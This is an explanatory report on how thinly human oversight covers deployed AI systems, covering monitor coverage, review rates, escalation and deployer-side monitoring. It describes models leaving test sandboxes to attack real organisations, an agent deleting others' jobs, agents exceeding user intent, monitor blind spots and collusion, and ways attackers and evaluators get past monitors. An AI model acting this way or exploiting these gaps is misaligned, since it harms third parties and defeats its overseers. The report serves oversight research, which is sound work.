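# Where human oversight attention runs thin in deployed AI systems

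## What does it mean for human oversight to run thin?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people observing an AI system's behaviour with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. But AI systems in everyday use hold more conversations and take more actions than people could review. People examine a small part, software checks some or all of the rest, and human attention ends up unevenly spread.

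Few AI products attract as much scrutiny as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI runs automated checks on conversations and has staff read some of them. Journalists write about its failures. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide has also sued OpenAI.

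FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, sells a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked the bear about dangerous household objects. When running on GPT-4o, it named likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, at times also advising the user to ask an adult. OpenAI told the group that it monitors its services for policy violations and offers other companies tools for detecting harmful content. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG reported the toy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

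That sequence does not show whether OpenAI's software failed to flag the bear's conversations or flagged some of them and nobody acted. The two failures look alike from outside, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Review, coverage and control

In a review, a person examines a particular output, conversation, action or system. Because people read slowly, companies first screen an AI system's activity with an automated monitor. The monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads the activity and marks, or flags, what looks harmful. Users can also flag items, for instance with a "report" button. Escalation means passing a flagged item to a person or to a more senior team.

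Coverage is the share of activity or systems that any check reaches, whether automated or human. It is easy to confuse with the review rate, which is the share of activity that a person examines. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, an automated monitor scans 900,000 of them, and staff read 300 of those. The company can truthfully announce that it monitors 90% of conversations, which is its coverage, even though its review rate is 0.03%.

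Whether oversight is thin also depends on whose checks one counts. Either the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which puts it to use, as FoloToy did and as a hospital or an employer might, could monitor the system. OpenAI has given toymakers the duty to "keep minors safe", as Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, though OpenAI also runs classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to help prevent harm to minors through its services.

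*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. It uses "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or during deployment, such as programmed limits, a sealed test environment, or a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to management and policy, and it works mainly by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a filter that blocks a reply before the user sees it is control, while an employee who reads the conversation the next morning and bans the account is exercising oversight.

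The distinction is not always clear, as Manheim and Homewood admit. A quality inspector on an automated production line may count as someone overseeing the machinery or as one part of a larger controlled system, depending on where management draws the boundary. They also allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time and can step in. Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly still, to cover anyone deliberately assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene, whether on a single output or on months of aggregate data. They judge the arrangement by whether harms become rarer or less severe.

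The broader sense is more useful for asking where people's attention goes, but the narrower distinction still matters because even a careful review after a harm can only help with repair and with the next case. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control, which is why the definition includes the authority to correct or stop the system.

### Three ways of running thin

Sometimes nothing monitors an AI system's activity. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Manheim and Homewood point out that the developer then generally has no oversight of what others do with it. That use goes unmonitored unless the deployer sets up its own checks.

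In other cases, only an automated monitor reviews what an AI system does. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months, and about 1,000 of them triggered alerts to staff. For the other sessions, the monitor's review may have been the only check. That could be adequate, depending on how much serious misbehaviour the monitor misses, which can't be determined from the number of alerts.

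Oversight also runs thin when a person reviews decisions but cannot review them well. Manheim and Homewood describe staff whose job is to approve a computer's decisions, in a system that was not designed to respect their judgment. They call the result a "veneer" of human oversight. For example, a benefits officer might have to confirm 200 automated refusals in an eight-hour shift, with a score on the screen and no case file. The review rate is 100%, but each family's claim gets a little over two minutes. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions that help identify the problem. Overseers need the relevant information, they have to notice it and interpret it correctly, they must be able and permitted to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. The benefits officer does not meet the first condition because the case file is missing. An officer with the full file but no power to reverse a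 refusal would meet that condition but still could not change the decision.

The remedies differ. Hiring reviewers doesn't help oversee activity that nobody records. Extending the monitor to more activity can make things worse for reviewers who already have more cases than they can read carefully.

### Salience and risk

Salience is how readily something draws notice, through fame, press coverage, complaints or powerful users. Kumma had little of it until November 2025 and a great deal soon afterwards. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) published a letter on AI toys that drew on PIRG's tests. FoloToy cites a follow-up in which PIRG found the product "better behaved" after safety updates. But the bear had been on sale with the same model inside before anyone tested it.

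Risk is a different quantity. It means expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity and summed over the cases exposed. Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could occur. When the cases are all alike, the sum reduces to a product:

risk = exposure × probability of harm per case × severity

The figures below are invented, with severity on an arbitrary scale where 1 is a minor upset.

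| Use | Conversations a day | Chance of harm in each | Severity | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous general chatbot | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Little-known dosing assistant in a few clinics | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Little-known text-adventure game | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

The clinic tool and the game are equally obscure, with equal exposure and equal odds of something going wrong, yet the clinic tool carries twice the chatbot's risk and the game a fiftieth of it. A reviewer therefore can't decide where to look from obscurity alone. Manheim and Homewood discuss a real game, AI Dungeon, and think oversight of it is arguably unnecessary because the underlying models have their own safeguards and the game adds little risk. They also caution that developers can easily call their entertainment products harmless without having thought about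 whether they are.

The long tail consists of the many deployments, languages and uses that are each small or little known but may together be large. Fifty games like the one in the table would match the famous chatbot's expected harm, but none of them would seem worth a reviewer's time on its own.

Data on real cases seldom include all the numbers needed to estimate risk. PIRG's test showed that Kumma could tell a child where to find matches. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many children had the bear, how often they asked such things, and how often an answer led to an injury, none of which adults can learn by testing one toy.

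### From an AI action to a human decision

A case goes through several steps between an AI system's action and a person's decision about it, and it can drop out at any of them. The system acts, say by answering a user or running a command, and a computer records the action. A monitor reads the record and scores it. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor flags the case and adds it to a queue. A reviewer opens the case and dismisses it, acts on it or escalates it. Someone with authority decides what to do, and the decision has to take effect.

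Human oversight first misses actions that no monitor covers, then harmful actions that score below the threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold catches more of these harmful actions but lengthens the review queue, so some flagged items may wait too long or never reach a person.

A better monitor eases that trade-off. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, to guide human reviewers at partner companies. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). If the older method had flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same number of abusive images. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%, and a team with time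 to review only 520 images could finish the queue instead of leaving 480 unopened. Reviewers would still not see abusive images that neither method flagged.

A case can also be dropped after a person has read it. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company's automated system had detected the account and sent it to human review. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral. Months later the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

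The monitor flagged the account and the queue brought it to staff, but they decided not to refer it to law enforcement. The right decision looks clearer in hindsight than it could have at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its staff read that month, or how many of those users went on to hurt no one. The company has since loosened its criteria for referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases staff reviewed and did not refer, we can't tell how selective they are.

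The ban did not fully keep the user out either. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it discovered the user's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. Something similar may have happened with the teddy bear. Landymore writes that FoloToy kept claiming to offer OpenAI models after its suspension, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access was still revoked.

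Losses along the chain multiply. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple measure where nothing better exists. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 harmful actions, and assume some invented but not especially pessimistic rates. Monitors cover 90% of the actions, or 900, and flag 70% of those, or 630. Staff review 80% of the flags, or 504, and recognise the harm in 80% of the cases they review, or about 403. Three-quarters of the resulting interventions work, so people correct about 302 of the original 1,000 harmful actions. A manager who looked only at the reviewers' results would see 403 correct calls out of 504, a success rate of 80% that leaves out the 496 harmful actions that never reached a reviewer.

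## How much of their models' activity do AI companies have people check?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have disclosed enough to estimate how often people check the work that AI agents do inside the two companies. People there seem to check at most about one agent session in 10,000, and at Anthropic the figure may be nearer one in a million. These estimates don't cover customers' conversations. The available figures for those are for things such as banned accounts, not how many conversations staff have read.

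### Coding agents inside the companies

An agent at an AI company may be able to change the company's software, use its computing clusters or help train its next model, so one bad session could do more damage than most chats. Agents also produce far more work than staff could read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Large research runs would take much longer to read. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, estimates that one person would need some 3,500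 to 4,500 years to read them full time.

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. More serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor raised roughly 1,000 alerts over tens of millions of sessions. Pistillo and colleagues derive an escalation rate of 0.001–0.01% from these figures, equivalent to 1,000 alerts in 100 million sessions at the low end and in 10 million at the high end.

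OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly from "bespoke or local setups", and that it was working to close the gap. If sessions and traffic are roughly proportional, that could mean up to 10,000 of the 10 million sessions, ten times as many as the monitor escalated. Engineers who build custom setups may also be using them for unusual work, so the uncovered sessions may not resemble the others.

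Anthropic's figures come from two documents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the number of transcripts (records of agent sessions) that its monitors flag at roughly 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. The company's August 2026 Risk Report puts the number that people review at around 50 a week. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work backwards from the flags:

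- If monitors flag two transcripts in a thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week, and 50 reviews are 0.0001% of them.
- If monitors flag one in a thousand, the total is 100 million, and 50 reviews are 0.00005%.

They summarise the result more cautiously as a human review rate below 0.01%, which would hold even if the first estimate were a hundred times too low.

The estimate may need some of that margin, because the two documents may not describe quite the same weeks or traffic, and it covers only what Anthropic calls its "most-used internal platform". A transcript might also record anything from a two-minute errand to a run of more than a day, so the share of transcripts that people open could differ a good deal from the share of agent activity they examine. The estimate also leaves out the human oversight that engineers provide when they look over their own agents' work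 during the day, although it is hard to say how much of this they still do when the agents produce so much.

The review rate also doesn't show how much of the harm people see, because software filters the flags first and passes on those that look worst. Reading 50 cases a week might be plenty if the software ranked them perfectly, but if it ranked them no better than chance, reviewers could read for years without seeing a serious case.

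OpenAI's 1,000 escalations in five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same as Anthropic's 50. The published figures don't show whether this is coincidence or whether each company sets its filters more by how many cases a small team can handle than by how many sessions are suspicious.

### The labour of reading every flag

If a reviewer needed five minutes for each transcript, checking the 100,000 that Anthropic flags in a week would take about 8,300 hours. That is a week's work for about 208 people working 40 hours each, without breaks or meetings. At the same pace, the 50 transcripts that people do review would take a little over four hours.

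Five minutes per transcript is probably too short for the cases that matter most. Anthropic reports that the test runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At an hour each, reading every flagged transcript would take 2,500 people, and reading the weekly 50 would take one reviewer more than a full week.

A large AI company could presumably afford 208 reviewers, but their value depends on how many flags point to real problems. If one in a thousand did (an invented rate), the team would find 100 problems a week. Each reviewer would open about 480 transcripts a week and find a problem about once every two weeks. The company might do more good by spending the money on a better filter, or on more time for the cases that already reach a person.

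Small teams are also vulnerable because flags may arrive all at once. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take staff almost two years to clear at 50 reviews a week. Reviewers would surely speed up in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but it is unclear by how much.

Agents can also keep working while they wait for a person. In one case OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until 2.5 hours after that. Anthropic's reviewers almost always look at a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. They may still learn from a mistake at that point, but it is usually too late to interrupt it.

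### Where the monitors look inside Anthropic

Human reviewers can only choose from activity that the monitors have read, and coverage inside Anthropic has been very uneven. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the sampling rates from the company's report of the same name for two offline monitors, which read activity after it has happened.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
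|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent setups | All |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor for the first and third rows receives only the model's response. The other monitor also receives the prompt, and about half of the text from agent setups passes through it at some point.

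If a monitor picks 0.2% of exchanges independently at random, it has about an 86% chance of reading at least one from a session of 1,000 exchanges, but only about a 10% chance for a session of 50. It would still have to recognise any trouble in the session from what it read. According to the blog post on the Risk Report, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

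This only partly supports the idea that attention follows prominence. The best-covered traffic comes from the most common setups, which are the best known inside the company. But these setups are also the easiest to connect to a monitor, and they probably carry much of the risk because so much work runs through them. Fame in the ordinary sense seems to have little effect on coverage. Coverage is weakest for unusual uses, which nobody has connected to a monitor.

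Anthropic did not log the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. A larger review team would have made no difference because none of this activity was monitored.

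After this and other incidents, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most of its remaining internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The sampling rates in the table therefore describe the period before the change. Some internal agent use is still not covered, and this may again consist of unusual cases.

Another gap concerned contract workers, neither employees nor customers, whom Anthropic pays through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags,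 so there was no review queue that someone might have noticed was empty. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and there was no evidence of worrying misuse in them. That is reassuring about the outcome, as far as the later classifier can be trusted, but it doesn't explain how an important control could be off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

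### Test environments that nobody was watching

The most serious known lapses of 2026 happened during safety testing. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which models had got into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected.

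Anthropic had wanted to report quickly and had relied on an AI agent for that search of the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

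Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. People would have needed about 370 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each, so software had to do most of the reading. The conclusion that there was no fifth incident of this severity therefore rests largely on one Claude model's reading of other Claude models' work.

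Part of the reason nobody noticed earlier is plausibly that the transcripts looked normal for a cybersecurity exercise, in which the model is supposed to attack a target. A reviewer would have had to ask whether the target was real, and everyone involved believed that the environment was sealed. People had not checked that belief, even though the models were running with the fewest automatic restraints, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is standard in such tests.

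The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest of the three incidents first disclosed took place in April and went undetected for about three months, and the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement. The criticism seems fair as a description of the monitoring in place at the time. The episode also shows the effect of salience, since a competitor's embarrassment led Anthropic to examine records it already had.

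In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, the models acted against real targets. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it published its August Risk Report.

### Customers' conversations

AI companies monitor customers' use mostly to catch people misusing the model, and internal use mostly to catch the model misbehaving. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which suggests that people cannot be closely reviewing each case. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans.

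About one in ten appeals succeeded, but that is not the error rate for all bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Those users may have had better cases than the rest, or may have cared more about their accounts. The totals also leave out harmful accounts that Anthropic never identified. A random audit of banned and unbanned accounts would better measure both wrongful bans and missed harmful accounts.

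In October 2026 Anthropic described a method called self-assessment, in which Claude judges conversations it took part in. The company reported 78% and 94% agreement with a stronger classifier in two comparisons, at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the method wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless conversations. It also found misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is good evidence that it adds something. Nobody could have worked out how much misuse those other methods were missing by looking only at what they flagged.

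A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but the result depends on how rare the harm is. Take 10 million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, both invented numbers, and treat the 78% as the share of harmful conversations that the method catches:

- It flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and misses 220.
- It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which is 99,990.

A reviewer who opened the flags in random order would find a harmful conversation about once in every 129. Raising the detection rate to 94% barely helps with this, since 940 true flags would still sit among the same 99,990 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help enormously. There would then be about 1,000 false flags, and some 44% of the queue would be harmful. (That the example yields about 100,000 flags, like Anthropic's internal monitors, is a coincidence.)

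The 78% probably also overstates the detection rate. It measures agreement with another classifier, so it can stay high even if both miss the same kind of harm. Measuring the true rate would require cases that people had labelled independently, including a sample of conversations that neither system flagged.

Screening in two stages can shrink the queue. Anthropic does this in a system that blocks harmful exchanges as they happen. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can flag too much because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal to the user. If a second stage like this kept 95% of the true flags in the example and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 741 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, which would take about 145 hours to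 review at five minutes each. If the second classifier tended to make the same mistakes as the first and kept 10% of the false flags, the queue would contain nearly 10,000 harmless conversations and only 7% of it would be harmful. The second stage would not recover the 220 harmful conversations that the first stage missed in either case.

Classifiers also have a more basic limitation, because somebody has to decide what they should look for. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, lets analysts discover uses that they had not thought to search for. A model summarises each conversation with private details left out, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can then browse the groups. In one case Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The individual conversations had looked acceptable, and the abuse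 was visible only in the pattern across accounts.

Clio discards groups below a minimum size to protect users' privacy, so analysts may never see a harmful use that involves only a handful of users. Self-assessment complements grouping because it works on single conversations. Neither method can examine past conversations from customers whose data the company does not retain.

### Can monitors make up for so few readers?

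There is a reasonable case that automated monitors can make up for limited human review. A monitor can read a whole session within minutes, at any hour, and no affordable team of people could do that for millions of sessions. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they had not reported. It also runs several different models over each session, including older ones, so that one may catch what another misses. On this view, the human review rate is a poor measure of safety, and a company would gain much less from doubling it by having staff read random chats than from extending its monitors to the custom setups they don't reach.

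The case depends on how often monitors miss serious problems, and the evidence on that is mixed. After its security incidents, Anthropic tested whether its current tools would have caught them. New monitors that can block an action in real time caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have stopped all three main incidents, and those on its coding product would have stopped two. But a new offline monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it accepted as true the model's written claim to be in a simulation.

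That failure matters beyond the one incident because the monitor and the model made the same mistake. If their errors were independent, a second or third monitor would catch most of what the first one missed. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they oversee, or could even collude with them. There is now evidence of a shared blind spot, while collusion is more speculative. Using monitors from different model generations should reduce shared blind spots, though models from one company may have learned from much the same data. The comparison with employees' reports is also not a very demanding test, since it can't reveal behaviour that both the staff and the monitor missed.

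Outsiders have begun to test AI companies' monitoring. Apollo Research has placed deliberate failures in real agent sessions to measure what monitoring tools at OpenAI and Anthropic miss. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

The human step has had much less scrutiny. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers at either company, though seeded-error tests could provide one. The summaries are a particular concern because an Anthropic reviewer receives a case after software has selected and condensed it, so even a careful reader may miss a detail that the summary omits. In a trial that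 the paper cites, people whose AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. The trial concerned research decisions, not safety review, so the figure may not carry over, but it gives some reason to let reviewers open the original transcript and to count how often they then disagree with the summary.

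## Who watches the deployments that developers do not see?

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own agents. They have less say over the hospitals, banks and toymakers that use their models, and what they can observe there depends on how each customer accesses the model.

| How people use the model | What the developer can observe | Who else could review the use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's consumer app | Stored conversations and the account's history | Users, who can report a reply |
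| Programming interface, ordinary terms | Each request and reply, with a stored record for some models and features | The company that built the product |
| A cloud provider's own service | Little directly, because the provider processes and holds the data | The cloud provider and its customer |
| Zero-data-retention contract | Each request as it arrives, plus some flagged content | The customer |
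| Downloaded open weights | Nothing, unless someone passes information on | Whoever runs the model, or a company that hosts it |

### What a developer can see by each route

Developers have the fullest view of their consumer apps. Anthropic keeps what users of its Free, Pro and Max plans type and what Claude answers, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some business customers instead have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor responses once the model has answered. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI has never applied zero data retention to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

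Companies that build products on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model's developer receives the text but may not know who wrote it. A question about where to find matches could come from a child talking to an AI teddy bear or from an adult with a gas stove. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who said that knowing whether the users are children or doctors "changes the stakes". The toymaker knows that its users are children, so it could look for dangers that the developer would have to guess at.

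How far back a developer can look also varies. By default, Anthropic does not keep API conversations, but its *API and data retention* lists several exceptions. The company requires 30 days' storage for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. So Anthropic might have a month's record of one part of a customer's work and no record of another.

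Which company holds a customer's records can also depend on the cloud service. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and any content that the 30-day rule covers stays in Amazon's environment. When a customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon, Anthropic processes the data, so two hospitals could use the same model through Amazon and have different companies holding their records.

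Under zero data retention the developer can still screen each request as it comes in, and Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even then. It loses the ability to compare requests over time. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose an attacker spreads 300 variations evenly over 50 accounts, and a monitor that reads them one at a time has a 2% chance of flagging each. It would raise about six flags, mostly on different accounts. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of a million harmless requests, those six would sit among 1,000 false alarms, and nothing would connect them. A monitor that could compare a month of stored requests would have a much better chance of noticing 300 versions of the same prompt. (All these rates are invented.)

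The developer of an open-weight model cannot screen requests or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. A company that hosts the model for others could run checks, but nobody oversees a person who runs it on a private machine unless an employer or a regulator intervenes.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the stored record but gives the customer control of it. A public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23.

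Automated systems search a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists examples such as attempts to build cyberattack tools or biological weapons, and signs that someone is using stolen or leaked login credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the monitoring can also catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

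The prompts and responses stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer, and their staff cannot read the content. On Bedrock and on Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the whole system, so the data never leave the provider's environment.

When the monitor finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then looks up the flagged transcripts, investigates and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). This moves human review from the developer to the deployer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs that they now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

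That is probably manageable for the firms that helped design it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. Such firms already employ people to watch for insider misconduct. A regional hospital with two security staff would receive the same kind of alert, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to investigate it equally well.

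Customers also have a conflict of interest. Most will want to know if someone has stolen their credentials, but they may be less eager to report misuse by their own employees or by the company itself. Restricting EFS to eligible organisations should reduce this risk, but Anthropic's staff can no longer open a transcript and check. Anthropic also has to rely on customers' reports to learn how many of its flags were false alarms. A customer could test for missed cases by having its staff stage misuse and counting how much of it the monitor catches.

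The arrangement's storage terms do not cover the Files API or the code-execution tool, which have their own rules for customer data. Microsoft's Foundry platform was not yet supported when the beta opened. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option that let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ordinary zero data retention until EFS was ready. Classifiers still screened all of that traffic in real time, but for those customers Anthropic temporarily gave up the comparison across requests that had been its reason for the 30-day rule.

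OpenAI divides this work slightly differently. Its Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, also looks for patterns across interactions without showing the content to staff. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that customers can choose to share the relevant content if they want to appeal. OpenAI therefore doesn't need the customer to report a problem, but it may have to judge a serious case from the category and severity alone. The exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report under US law and keeps for staff to review even under zero data retention.

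### The case for letting developers see less

Customers have reasons beyond convenience to limit what developers see. People give AI systems medical histories, legal advice and unpublished financial results. A lawyer who lets an outsider read privileged material may break a duty to the client, and a bank has to control who sees information that could move share prices. Anthropic's customers told the company that their own staff need to review flags, because those staff already have the training and clearance to handle such material.

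Those staff may also make better reviewers. A bank's security team would know that the employee who asked Claude to break into a server was carrying out an authorised test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess or ask. And a developer that never holds the conversations can't leak them, have them stolen or be ordered by a court to hand them over.

Removing names does not fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. They also cite work on a trade-off between privacy and detail, in which a summary vague enough to protect everyone may be too vague to investigate.

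Still, the privacy argument is strong against letting a developer's staff read conversations at will, but weaker against software that scans content inside the customer's own storage. Anthropic's ordinary 30-day arrangement already restricts staff access. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open retained content, for example after a flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. For employees, privacy might even favor review by Anthropic, because under EFS a colleague in the security department reads flagged transcripts, and some employees would surely prefer a stranger.

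### What practitioners say gets in the way

If more of the work falls to deployers, it matters whether they know how to do it. NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects the difficulties that practitioners and researchers described. The institute ran three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a larger session. These figures add up to 216, though the report gives a total of over 250. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers.

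Participants complained that there is no accepted standard for what an organisation should monitor or what it should do when it finds an anomaly. The right measure depends on how the system is used, so it is hard to build one tool for everybody. Deployers often lack reliable correct answers to compare an AI system's outputs with, and they struggle to tell when its performance has drifted. Even collecting the records can be difficult if the system runs across several companies' machines.

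Companies also often don't share information with each other. Developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them, and deployers can't inspect the model. Some obstacles are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. Participants noted commercial obstacles as well: companies have little incentive to report incidents, and nobody will build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

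Monitoring costs more when it needs people, and organisations have trouble hiring qualified staff. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, a bias distinct from following fame, in which people search where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. For example, a hospital might track how quickly its AI system responds, because the software records this automatically, but never check whether the answers are right, because that would take a clinician's time.

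The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An employer that discovers a fault in a model can stop using the model but must rely on the developer to repair it, and the developer may never hear of the fault.

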